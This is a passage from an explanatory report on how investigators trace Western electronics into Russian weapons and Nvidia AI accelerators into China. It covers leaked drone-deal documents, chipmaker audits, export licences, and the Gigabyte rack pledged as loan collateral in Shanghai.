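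Some routes didn't depend on Hong Kong alone. *In Plain Sight* (Byrne, Karlovskyi and Somerville, 2023), a Royal United Services Institute report, found that Compel, one of Russia's main distributors of microelectronics, imported large volumes of Western parts through Germany as well as Hong Kong after the invasion. A Wall Street Journal analysis of Russian customs records, summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China aids Russia's war in Ukraine, trade data shows*, found that some Chinese-made DJI quadcopters went to Russia through the UAE and that a Chinese retailer delivered others directly.

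Import records can be wrong, because importers can misdescribe their goods and clerks make mistakes. The Trade Integrity Project, a free database of companies that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia, warns users to verify its information before acting on it. Import records are also of little help in tracing parts in North Korean weapons, since no vendor sells detailed records of North Korea's imports. To trace the European parts in the North Korean missiles, investigators still need the wholesalers' own records.

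### Leaked correspondence

In February 2024 a hacking group called Prana Network released 10 gigabytes of data from Sahara Thunder, the Iranian front company that helped sell Shahed drones to Russia. The release included 10,685 emails and attachments, mostly about shipping oil. Another 45 documents concerned Alabuga, the Russian company that set up a factory to build the drones. *Airborne Axis* (2025), a study by the American non-profit research group C4ADS, uses these documents to reconstruct the deal.

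The documents describe a November 2022 agreement under which Sahara Thunder would provide 6,000 drone kits, along with blueprints, source code and training, for about US$1.75 billion. They also describe a July 2023 contract under which Sahara Thunder would supply tools and equipment through a UAE intermediary, Generation Trading FZE. A subsidiary of Alabuga would pay by wire transfer into Generation Trading's account at the Dubai branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. Another document lists Generation Trading as the sender of rolled steel and steel wire worth 100 million dirhams (US$27.2 million).

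The buyer also paid in gold. A handwritten form from March 2023 records about 1.8 tonnes of it, worth US$104 million. WikiIran, which publishes leaked Iranian documents, has an addendum from February 2023 that lists Alabuga as the buyer, Sahara Thunder as the supplier and Generation Trading as a third party.

A trace request would not have produced any of this. An investigator who followed a manufacturer's reply to Generation Trading would have found a company that exists to keep the companies on either side of it apart, and that had every reason not to answer. The leak names both of those companies, as well as the bank.

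However, investigators can't get leaks on demand, and they must decide how far to trust them. C4ADS could not establish who was behind the hack. It notes that Iranian opposition groups, regional rivals and foreign powers all had motives, and it doesn't vouch for the documents' accuracy. It compared the documents with drone parts from the battlefield and with ship and aircraft movements. Those checks make the overall deal very plausible, and Russia did go on to build the drones, but the checks can't confirm that a particular payment took place.

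The leak also concerns a deal between companies chosen by governments, which involved contracts, delegations and invoices. A Hong Kong broker selling 2,000 regulators may have arranged the sale in a few text messages. A network can also change after publication. After the American sanctions of April 2024, Sahara Thunder changed its name to Bani Tejarat Kousha, and by April 2025 it was in liquidation.

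### Subpoenas, bank records and seizures

Prosecutors can sometimes obtain similar evidence by order. Maxim Marchenko, a Russian citizen who ran companies in Hong Kong, was part of a network that bought American microdisplays, which have military uses, for customers in Russia. American authorities arrested him in September 2023, and he pleaded guilty to money laundering and smuggling in February 2024, according to Sayari, another vendor of trade data. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in July 2024.

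Bank transfers were important in the Marchenko case. Prosecutors said his shell companies had sent more than $1.6 million to the United States to pay for the displays. Kharon found from corporate and trade records that his Hong Kong companies had also shipped microelectronics through a shell company in Mongolia, so an investigator with only the shipping papers might have looked for a customer there.

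Foreign companies often pay each other in dollars, and those payments usually pass through a bank in the United States. This gives American prosecutors an unusual advantage, because they can order that bank to hand over its records even when both companies are abroad. Paying in gold and dirhams avoided this in the Sahara Thunder deal, as C4ADS points out. If both companies use the same Hong Kong bank and pay in local currency, prosecutors in New York need help from the Hong Kong authorities.

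UN panels and CAR may learn what a bank's files contain if a government tells them or if the files come out in court. They also depend on governments for seizures, and officials can search only a small part of the trade. From January to October 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion of high-priority goods in more than 800,000 transactions, or about $11,000 per transaction, according to figures given to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

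### What manufacturers could already see

In early 2024 BIS gave customs data to AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments and asked them to compare it with their records of direct customers, their distributors' customers and any later buyers they knew of. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, all four found companies that posed a risk of diversion to Russia and took steps to end sales to them. AMD then ran its own search and reported another 11 companies to BIS in June.

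Manufacturers usually can't see beyond one or two layers of distribution, but in these cases they had a record of the risky buyer and hadn't compared it with anything. The subcommittee argued that the manufacturers could have bought similar data the year before. Elina Ribakova of the Kyiv School of Economics told the subcommittee that banks, but no chip makers, contacted her institute after it published a study of Russian imports in June 2023.

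Texas Instruments sold chips directly through its website, where it did not seem to require the name of an end user. When BIS asked about purchases by a person who appeared to be involved in supplying Russia, the company could provide only a ticked box saying the goods were not for military use. A trace of those chips would have failed at the first buyer, even though no distributor was involved.

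In July 2023 someone sent Texas Instruments the names of parts on their way to Russia and photographs of the boxes. The seller was a customer of Texas Instruments' largest distributor. Texas Instruments investigated, and both companies blocked the customer, but Texas Instruments didn't audit the distributor's export controls, although its contracts allowed it to.

The subcommittee found that none of the four companies audited all its distributors' export controls every year. Texas Instruments and Intel did not routinely audit their distributors, although Intel's contracts require distributors to follow the rules (Shepardson, 2024, *Senate panel to question US semiconductor firms on Russian weapons*). An AMD official told the subcommittee that distributor audits were "not difficult". AMD planned an audit to check whether distributors were really selling to the resale customers they reported,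 which would directly test the list of names a trace relies on.

Analog Devices, which had stopped sales to brokers and resellers, also screened customers and blocked $66 million of sales in its 2023 financial year, about half a percent of its revenue. A manufacturer can therefore afford to refuse suspicious orders, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those orders would have gone to Russia or how many buyers found the same chips elsewhere.

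Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Calls for Chipmakers to Boost Export Compliance, Scrutinize Distributors* (2024) reported the manufacturers' reply that the chips in Russian weapons tended to be many years old and that some were low-tech parts outside export controls. The point about low-tech parts is right and important, but the argument about age was getting weaker by then, since Spleeters had told the subcommittee that a growing share of the American chips CAR was finding dated from after the invasion.

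### New duties, and the distributors' reply

BIS has also tried to give sellers better warnings. It sends companies letters naming customers or suppliers that may be diverting goods, and in July 2024 it recommended that exporters check everyone in a transaction against the Trade Integrity Project. Its listing of eight Hong Kong addresses goes beyond a warning, because exporters need a licence to send goods covered by the rule to any company there, including a newly opened one.

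A rule about addresses catches people who keep the same office and change the company name, such as the owners in Kharon's office-suite example. But they can easily avoid it by hiring a different secretarial firm, and it also affects honest tenants. It helps a trace mainly by giving investigators a link between sellers that share an address.

Since March 2024, the EU has required its companies to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts when they sell certain sensitive goods to buyers in most non-EU countries. The rule covers the high-priority electronics found in Russian weapons and applies to sales to Hong Kong, Singapore and the UAE, but not to close partners such as the United States and Japan. The contract must include a remedy for breach, and a seller that learns of a breach must tell its national authority.

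The European Commission's suggested wording goes further. Under it, the buyer agrees to watch for resellers who would defeat the ban and to give the seller information about compliance within two weeks of a request. If sellers use this wording, it could help a trace considerably, because a manufacturer would have a contractual right to an answer, while CAR can only ask for one.

Still, the clause binds only the first buyer outside the EU. If a Hong Kong distributor sells to a trader who then sells to Russia, the manufacturer can take action against the distributor but has no contract with the trader. The distributor might have signed in good faith, with no idea what the trader does. A dishonest distributor would sign anyway, and the manufacturer would need evidence of the re-export to act.

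Distributors argue that they can't judge what a general-purpose part is for any better than manufacturers can, and CAR largely supports them. Distributors may even know less, since Hayes says manufacturers often have information that would expose a suspicious order and distributors usually don't. For instance, a manufacturer might notice that one customer had placed the same order with three distributors in a week, while each distributor would see only one small order.

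Hayes also gives a British example of information that disappears at the first sale. The UK export-control entry PL9009 covers aircraft parts and applies only to Iran. Many British companies that don't sell to Iran lawfully treat these parts as uncontrolled and don't spend money recording the classification. If a part later ends up in Iran, their customer may be able to say truthfully that they didn't know it was controlled.

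The distributors' argument is weak for some parts. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, points out that military-grade chips differ from ordinary ones in their temperature range, fault tolerance and testing, and cost more. It argues that suppliers of these chips always know the end user. "Always" is too strong, since a buyer can lie, but a supplier can more easily question an order for a chip that works at extreme temperatures than one for a common relay. Most of the parts CAR finds are ordinary commercial products, so this helps with relatively few traces.

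The subcommittee compared chip companies with banks, which must check their customers and report suspicious payments. American authorities imposed two penalties of $37.5 million on TD Bank in 2013 for failing to report suspicious activity in time. But moving money between accounts creates a record that the bank must keep, while a trader can deliver a reel of chips by van without telling anyone. The comparison is therefore a fair criticism of manufacturers that didn't check the records they had, but a weaker criticism of a distributor three sales from the weapon.

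### What changed in the trade

Russia's imports of battlefield goods fell sharply after the sanctions and then recovered. According to Kyiv School of Economics figures quoted by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, they averaged $1.04 billion a month before the sanctions and $565 million a month in the first six months afterwards. They returned to about the pre-sanctions level in the next six months, and from January to October 2023 they averaged $932 million a month, about 10% below that level. *Russia's Military Capacity and the Role of Imported Components* (Bilousova, Gribanovskiy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same recovery and China's growing role as a channel.

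Hong Kong's exports of integrated circuits to Russia doubled to $400 million in 2022, according to Sayari. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2024) found that mainland China and India sold more to Russia in 2023 than in 2022.

The four American chip companies' own data shows the change of route more directly. Their combined exports to Armenia, Finland, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Turkey nearly doubled in units between 2021 and 2022. Exports then fell somewhat, but in 2023 they were still more than 550 times the 2021 level for Kazakhstan, nearly 12 times for Armenia and 2.4 times for Turkey.

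Increases like Kazakhstan's are dramatic because so few chips went there before. Hong Kong and mainland China received far more chips than any of these countries, and the four companies' exports to both fell every year from 2021 to 2023. Tighter checks may have contributed, but China's total chip imports also dropped significantly in 2023, so a weak market probably explains some of the fall.

By 2024 the pressure seemed to be having some effect in Hong Kong. A US Commerce Department official told Reuters that July that the city's shipments of high-priority goods to Russia had been 28% lower in January to May than a year earlier. The comparison covers only five months, and some of the goods may have gone by another route.

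Russian buyers have also paid more. Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated that the prices of export-controlled goods from China to Russia rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same goods sold to other countries. Import values therefore overstate the quantity of goods Russia is getting. If the value of its battlefield imports had fallen by 10% and all prices had risen by 87%, it would be getting about half the quantity it did before. That is a rough upper limit on the loss, because the price estimate covers only China and a longer period, and a higher average price can also reflect better goods.

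High chip prices still hurt a missile factory less than shortages do, and the effect differs between weapons. CAR examined a Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024. Of its components made in 2021, 29% were Russian, compared with 90% of those made in 2023 and 94% of those made in 2024. This is one missile, and foreign parts made in 2024 would have had little time to reach the factory before the missile was built between April and June that year. Still, the figures suggest that its builders had replaced many foreign parts with Russian ones.

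The Shahed-type drones show no such change. CAR examined nearly 2,000 components in 20 of them from 2022 to 2024 and identified the brand owner of more than 1,400. All but 15 were foreign. Russia makes these drones in large numbers from ordinary commercial parts, which distributors can sell with the fewest questions and investigators find hardest to trace.

In December 2024 Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, wrote to the commerce secretary about a Bloomberg report that Russia's military was still buying Texas Instruments chips. He complained that the chips were coming through front companies in Hong Kong (Fortune, 2024). Texas Instruments answered that any shipment of its chips to Russia was "illicit and unauthorized" and that it acted on evidence of diversion.

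ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) reported that European parts were still reaching Russia in early 2026, citing research by an advocacy group, the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation. Samuel Bickett, who spoke to ICIJ about the findings, blamed Ukraine's allies for failing to coordinate which suppliers they sanction and for moving too slowly against the trading networks. Infineon, the German chip maker, told ICIJ that monitoring resale over a product's whole life was "extremely challenging".

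## How does an AI accelerator get from the chip designer to a data centre?

Infineon's complaint about monitoring resale applies only partly to AI accelerators. A few large customers buy much of the output, but chip designers still sell many accelerators through other firms, so they don't always know which data centre a unit ended up in.

### From the design to a finished server

Nvidia, the largest designer of accelerators, owns no chip factories. According to the *Business* section of its annual report for the fiscal year to January 2026, TSMC and Samsung make the silicon wafers, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the finished products. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also outsources its manufacturing.

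Up to this point the goods are easy to follow, because all these companies work to Nvidia's orders. The tester handles each finished accelerator individually, so testing is the natural time to record its serial number. The wafer manufacturer knows which batch the chips came from but has no reason to learn who will use them.

Nvidia delivers accelerators as modules, larger assemblies or whole racks. One of its designs joins 72 accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors in a liquid-cooled rack. For smaller machines, a server maker such as Dell, Supermicro or Gigabyte typically installs a board with eight accelerators in a chassis with processors, storage and power supplies, and gives the finished server its own serial number.

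The server maker is then best placed to know which accelerators are in which server. A similar record linked an ignition box to a Czech jet engine. If a later owner moves the accelerators to another chassis, the serial numbers on the chassis and the accelerators will lead to different sales. Investigators should therefore check the accelerators' serial numbers, which Nvidia's management software displays without the server having to be opened.

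*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, a report in the American trade magazine CRN, describes an order from late 2023 that prosecutors cite in the indictment. The order was for 232 servers at a total price of $61,788,560, or about $266,000 each. Each server holds eight accelerators, so that is about $33,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server's other parts.

### Who buys from Nvidia

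In its report for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) divides its buyers into direct and indirect customers. Direct customers buy from Nvidia. They include server makers, distributors, cloud companies, developers of AI models, and system integrators, which assemble, install and resell complete computing systems. Indirect customers buy Nvidia's products from a direct customer, usually a system integrator or distributor.

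In the first half of the fiscal year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue, or about $78 billion together. Nvidia doesn't name them.

Nvidia's revenue in the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, was $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data-centre products. Hyperscale companies, which run the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion (about 56%) of the data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion, nearly three times the figure of a year earlier, came from AI clouds (smaller companies that rent out accelerators), industrial firms and other enterprises. Resellers probably matter most for sales to this group, though Nvidia doesn't publish its sales by sales channel.

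A sale through a middleman can still be easy to trace. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in the annual report, estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Many of these Taiwanese companies presumably build servers to order for a cloud company, so the user is known before building starts.

Nvidia knows more about its customers' customers than a relay maker does. It uses purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data to estimate what they buy. But if an integrator buys 500 accelerators for three projects, Nvidia's invoice lists only the integrator. The three customers appear on the integrator's invoices, which Nvidia may not see.

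When Nvidia sells through a server maker, the server maker's customer is the first company without a sales contract with Nvidia. Suppose Dell sells a server to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which sells it to a local integrator. The reseller has a contract with Dell, but the integrator has no contract with Dell or Nvidia. Some resellers join Nvidia's partner network, which gives Nvidia some influence over them, but a firm can buy a server from a reseller without joining the network. If Nvidia sells racks directly to a cloud company, a company without an Nvidia contract gets the hardware only if the cloud company resells it.

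### Why the invoice goes to Singapore

At least $21 billion of the goods that Nvidia billed to Singapore in the fiscal year to January 2025 went somewhere else, although its published figures used to make Singapore look like one of its largest markets. Nvidia billed $23.7 billion there that year, 18% of its revenue, according to Voronoi (2025), a data-graphics site. Less than 2% of its revenue, at most about $2.6 billion, came from goods shipped there.

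Companies have hardware billed to one country and shipped to another so that they can handle their invoices in one place. An American cloud company might run its purchasing through a subsidiary in Singapore and order racks for a data centre in Ohio. Nvidia would send the invoice to Singapore and the racks to Ohio, and would have counted the sale as Singaporean.

In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia billed 22% of its revenue, or $10.2 billion, to Singapore. It reported that more than 99% of the revenue from export-controlled data-centre processors billed there came from orders by customers based in the United States, so it is very unlikely that most of the money was for smuggled chips. But 1% of $10.2 billion is about $100 million, enough for some 3,000 accelerators at $33,000 each, so a few large diversions are still possible.

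The figure also leaves out the sales that matter most for a trace through a reseller. If a server maker sells 50 servers to a company in Singapore, Nvidia's customer is the server maker. Nvidia sends the invoice wherever the server maker wants it, and the buyer in Singapore doesn't appear in Nvidia's geographic figures.

Nvidia has since switched to sorting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. For the same quarter of 2025, this raised the American figure from $23.5 billion to $32.9 billion and the figure for China and Hong Kong from $2.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Singapore is no longer listed separately. The new method gives a better idea of who is buying but, like the old one, doesn't show where the goods went.

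Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong was $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026. Its shipments to China of Hopper data-centre products, the older generation that the US government allows it to sell there in small amounts under licence, came to less than $0.9 billion. The rest could include gaming graphics cards and goods delivered outside China, but Nvidia doesn't break it down.

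An investigator should therefore ask the seller for the delivery address as well as the invoice. The seller and the freight company should both have the address on the shipping papers. That address may still be a warehouse, as in the Yemen cases where a logistics company received the goods for someone else.

### Licences and written promises

In February 2026, Nvidia said that American rules require a licence to export its most powerful products to China, including Hong Kong, and to other countries such as Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam. The rules also require one if a buyer elsewhere has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China.

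The licence requirement does not cover Malaysia or Singapore. A server for a Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur would normally need no licence, so no official would have reviewed the buyer. The licence rules are much stricter for accelerators than for relays, but investigators tracing an accelerator along this route would find as little in government files as those tracing a relay. A January 2025 rule would have required licences worldwide, but the US government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

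The ownership rule also depends on facts that a seller may struggle to check. A company in Singapore needs a licence if its ultimate parent is Chinese and usually doesn't if that parent is Singaporean. The seller can't search Singapore's register of controllers, so it relies heavily on what the buyer tells it.

Licensed sales leave a better record, since the applicant and the Bureau of Industry and Security should both have the licence file. The United States has granted licences for small numbers of the H200, a Hopper accelerator, to specific customers in China, and each unit must be inspected in the United States first. Licences can also set conditions on installation, maintenance and use. The Chinese government has restricted these purchases, so Nvidia has shipped only a fraction of what the licences allow.

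When a sale needs no licence, the main safeguard is whatever conditions the seller sets. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese server maker, says it requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers to unauthorised destinations, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). It says it also bars them from renting out the computing power to entities with Chinese backing, and will stop shipments at once if it finds that a customer has broken the agreement.

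Gigabyte also keeps usable serial-number records. In November 2026 it used them to match servers reportedly found in Shanghai with a sale to a Malaysian customer about a year earlier. It could therefore name the first buyer, at least privately, which many makers of small components can't do.

As TechSpot points out, a server maker can't tell from a signed promise where a rack goes after it leaves the loading dock. Gigabyte hasn't described any later visits to its customers. Gigabyte's threat to stop shipments would worry a cloud company that plans to order again, but not a trader set up for one deal. A reseller is also making a promise about customers it may not control.

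The order for 232 servers shows how checks before a sale can work. According to the US indictment, an American reseller placed the order for a company in Thailand, but the real destination was China. The server maker, which CRN identifies as probably Supermicro, noticed that the emails included someone from a Hong Kong company but nobody from the Thai one. The chip designer, probably Nvidia, also had to vet the order, and its staff were suspicious too. The server maker put the order on hold and refunded the deposit.

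These are allegations against three people, all in federal custody by late March 2026. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro in the case. Nvidia told CRN that the case proved its checks worked. The checks did stop this order, but partly because the buyers had copied the wrong people into an email. A few weeks later the reseller asked for 500 accelerators for a different Thai company and supplied a certificate naming that company as the end user. So a middleman can supply the name on such a certificate, just as it can supply the end users listed in component traces.

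### Installation, rental and repair

A rack of accelerators needs a lot of electricity, cooling and network cabling, so somebody has to plan the site. A server maker or system integrator often does the installation, and its job record should include an address, a date and perhaps the serial numbers. The record is better evidence than an invoice because a technician has seen the machine running. But it helps a trace only if the installer worked at the final site, and a dishonest buyer can take delivery at a warehouse and hire its own technicians to install the machines in another country.

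The data centre's operator usually keeps an inventory as well. If it is a cloud company, it also knows who rents the accelerators from its account and payment records, which nobody else in the chain is likely to have. The renter may not be the final user. For instance, Nvidia says that hyperscale companies use capacity from smaller AI clouds, and the hyperscale companies could be serving their own customers.

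Renting makes Gigabyte's rule about Chinese-backed users harder to enforce than its rule about moving servers. An official making an end-use check would find a rented server at its documented location, but would need the cloud company's customer records to learn who was using it.

The sellers may also hear from an accelerator's owner for years, because Nvidia provides technical support and sells software for its products, and owners need repairs. A warranty claim normally includes the serial number, so the server maker may get a new record of who has the machine. Someone with a smuggled server has a good reason not to make a claim, so a lack of repair records doesn't show that a server is where it should be.

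Nvidia has become more closely involved with some AI clouds. In the quarter to July 2026 it introduced agreements under which a cloud company buys Nvidia's products and Nvidia commits to buying computing capacity from it, typically for six years. These commitments came to $36 billion. Nvidia may also receive a share of what the cloud company earns from other customers, and would presumably need some information about the rentals to calculate that share. But Nvidia selects these partners, so they are unlikely to include smugglers.

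### An accelerator server and a voltage converter

| | Voltage converter | Accelerator server |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Cents to a few dollars | About $266,000 in the order of late 2023 |
| Units sold | Billions a year across all makers | Perhaps five million Nvidia accelerators a year, several to a server |
| Identifying mark | Lot or date code shared by a batch | Serial numbers for the server and each accelerator |
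| Licence duty | Usually none | US licence for China, some other countries and Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere |
| First buyers | Several distributors and often many direct customers | Fewer and larger; three brought in 44% of Nvidia's revenue in half a year |
| Contact after sale | Normally none | Often warranty, repairs, support and software |

The figure of five million is a rough estimate. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing products, excluding networking, was $162.4 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026. At $33,000 each, that would be about 4.9 million accelerators. The price comes from one order, includes parts Nvidia didn't make, and predates the newer models, so the true number could be half or double the estimate.

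Even ten million accelerators would be a tiny number next to the billions of chips that Texas Instruments sells. An hour of paperwork for a $266,000 server adds almost nothing to its price. A list of every accelerator Nvidia sold in a year, with its serial number and first buyer, would fit on a laptop. Keeping the list up to date would be harder, because every later seller would have to report its buyer.

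## Where have traces of AI servers broken so far?

The clearest test of whether a serial number can extend a trace came in November 2026, when Bloomberg reporters found the serial number of an Nvidia rack in Chinese loan documents and looked up who had built it. Three days after they published, the manufacturer said it had sold the rack to a customer in Malaysia. Nobody has publicly traced the rack from that customer to the Shanghai data centre where it reportedly ended up.

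### The rack in Shanghai

Shanghai Shuoyao, a Chinese company, borrowed 96 million yuan (US$14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank and offered computing hardware as collateral. Documents submitted to Chinese regulators in November included a serial number for a GB300 NVL72, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. This rack holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra accelerators, which require an American licence to ship to China. The documents gave its location as the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre linked to Alice Huang, the founder of the Singapore company Megaspeed.

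A serial number identifies the machine a lender can seize and makes it harder to pledge the same rack to two banks. Shuoyao therefore had a reason to supply serial numbers, which a smuggler would normally keep secret. A bank in Shanghai also has little reason to care about American export rules.

The documents are good evidence that Shuoyao told a bank it had this rack, but weaker evidence that the rack was in Shanghai, because a dishonest borrower could pledge equipment it doesn't have or copy a number from another machine. A bank would probably inspect the hardware before lending against it. Still, on 30 November Gigabyte, which built the rack, was investigating whether the one in Shanghai was the one it had sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026).

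The loan was probably too large to be secured by this rack alone. At $33,000 per accelerator, the price in the late-2023 order, the rack would have cost about $2.4 million, and even twice that would cover only a third of the loan. Restricted hardware may sell for much more in China, but it seems more likely that Shuoyao also pledged other equipment, which may or may not have been restricted.

#### From the serial number to a customer

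*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg ran the serial number through a public warranty database, which showed that Gigabyte had built the rack. This step needed nobody's cooperation, whereas it can take months for a chip from a drone.

Identifying the rack's first buyer did need Gigabyte's cooperation. When Bloomberg asked, the company declined to name the buyer, citing its policy. Bloomberg published on Friday 27 November. By Monday Gigabyte had matched the serial number with its own records and told a press conference that it had shipped the equipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

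Good records helped make the trace fast, but Gigabyte also had an unusually strong reason to look. Its shares fell nearly 6% that Monday morning, on a day when the Taiwanese market rose. A Hong Kong broker that sold some relays to the wrong customer would not face that pressure, because its shares aren't publicly traded.

The account also comes from Gigabyte itself, which has an obvious interest in showing that its sale was lawful and that anything improper happened later. The company named a country and a rough date but not the customer, so nobody outside it can check the rest.

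#### Was there an export licence?

Gigabyte says it obtained an export permit before it shipped the rack. According to 黃 (2026), *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國、盤中挫逾半根停板！ 技嘉急澄清：合法出口馬來西亞*, the company's stock-exchange filing refers only to an export permit. DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had received permission from the American side. The claim relies on Gigabyte's own statements because the company has not published the permit, as Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) points out.

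An American licence would be a little surprising, because a sale to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia normally needed none at the time. The customer's parent company may have been in a country that the American rules cover, or Gigabyte may have sought a licence out of caution. The permit could also have been Taiwanese, since Taiwan has its own licences for exports of strategic goods.

A licence file would be the best record for the trace that anyone has mentioned so far, because the application should name the buyer and the intended user, and a government would hold a copy. Officials could then approach the customer without waiting for Gigabyte to identify it. But Gigabyte said on 30 November that neither American officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors and investigators had contacted it.

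If the licence is real and the rack in Shanghai is the same one, an official review did not keep the rack where it was supposed to be. The same happened with the Dutch jet engines that went to Hong Kong. Unlike the engines' importer, Gigabyte's customer was apparently still in business and still buying. Gigabyte believed it had sent the customer more small shipments after the rack.

#### Between Malaysia and Shanghai

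Gigabyte says it doesn't know how the rack could have reached Shanghai. It was comparing its internal records with customs papers and had asked the customer for proof of where the equipment went, according to 黃. If the customer still has the rack, it can show the machine and its serial number, and the loan documents would then be wrong. If the customer sold the rack, its invoice should name the buyer. If the customer doesn't answer, Gigabyte can stop shipments and pursue it for breach of contract, but can't search its office.

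Gigabyte called the rack a sample machine and said the customer accounted for a small share of its revenue, according to Voltgrid News. A sample may attract less attention than a large order, though this one cost several million dollars.

Moving the rack should have left a trail. Nvidia's chief executive once argued that these racks were too big to smuggle. They stand about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, so somebody would have had to arrange freight, lifting equipment and a site with enough power and cooling. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips, so a lawful shipment from Malaysia to China would be on file there. An unlawful one should at least appear in a carrier's records under some description.

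Nobody has published any such papers. The Malaysian customer is the last known custodian in Gigabyte's records. Others can't send that customer a trace request without knowing its name, so for them the trail from the manufacturer's end stops at Gigabyte. The next known holder is Shuoyao, and there could be anywhere from zero to half a dozen companies between it and the Malaysian customer.

Unlike most component traces, this one has a company with customers and a bank account at each end. An investigator with legal powers in Malaysia or China could start from one of those companies and work towards the middle of the chain. American officials would need help from the Malaysian or Chinese government.

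#### Other hardware at the same site

A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a finance-leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Its documents described a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, at the same data centre. Stan reports that Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 accelerators. If each held eight, the total would be 256.

The published accounts of Kezhan's documents describe the hardware but don't give serial numbers. Nvidia's customers have built many GB200 servers, so a description can't be matched to one sale. Kezhan apparently had more machines than the one rack at Shuoyao, but there is less information for tracing them.

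According to AsiaOne, Reuters examined a larger set of financing records from China's central bank and identified up to $270 million of AI computing equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang had used to raise money. Much of it was listed at the same data centre. The Gigabyte rack, at roughly $2.4 million, would be about 1% of the $270 million. The rest isn't necessarily restricted hardware, and "up to" suggests the total is somewhat uncertain.

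Loan records are a new kind of evidence for traces, but they could become less useful. Borrowers may leave out serial numbers now that they know reporters read the records. Lenders will still want the numbers, though, so some records will probably remain useful.

### Megaspeed

The evidence connecting the rack with Megaspeed is circumstantial. The data centre has ties to Megaspeed's founder, and the company has subsidiaries in Malaysia, where the rack's first buyer was. Shipping records from ImportGenius, a trade-data company, show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers that included a Gigabyte unit.

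None of this identifies the buyer. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed had shipped Nvidia equipment to the site, according to Voltgrid News, and Shuoyao described its ties with Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. About a fifth of Gigabyte's shipments go to Southeast Asia, so it may well have other Malaysian customers.

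Megaspeed is a better example of a trace that begins with the buyer. The company started in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Customs data show that it imported more than 136,000 Nvidia accelerators, worth more than $4.6 billion, from 2023 to late 2025, but Nvidia's records list about 86,000 (EconoTimes, *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*, 2026).

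The customs figures work out to about $34,000 per accelerator, close to the price in the late-2023 order. This suggests that the entries mostly cover data-centre accelerators rather than cheap graphics cards. The 50,000 accelerators that are not in Nvidia's records would then be worth about $1.7 billion.

But the 50,000 accelerators missing from the list may still be in data centres. If Megaspeed brought 86,000 accelerators into one country and then moved 50,000 of them to a subsidiary in another, import records would count those 50,000 twice, for a total of 136,000. Some could also have come through server makers whose sales Nvidia didn't attribute to Megaspeed, or some may have gone elsewhere. Comparing the two totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the serial numbers of the accelerators in each total could.

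Nvidia received a request for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and an on-site check followed in June. Nvidia says its checks found no indication of diversion, but how much that means depends on what the inspectors counted. If they started from a list of 86,000 serial numbers and found every machine, they would have shown that those 86,000 were in place that month but learned nothing about accelerators that weren't on the list.

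In November 2026, about seventeen months after the June check, the United States put Megaspeed and several related companies on its trade blacklist, citing a risk that advanced chips would be diverted to unauthorised users. Under American rules, officials can list a company because it poses a significant risk, without proving that any particular chip was diverted, so the listing is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show where any chips went. Around the same time, Nvidia reportedly stopped AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

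Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025. On the public evidence, Megaspeed is the last known holder of the hardware it imported. Customs records revealed the size of its purchases, but no published record shows a specific accelerator moving from Megaspeed to another holder.

### The Supermicro indictment

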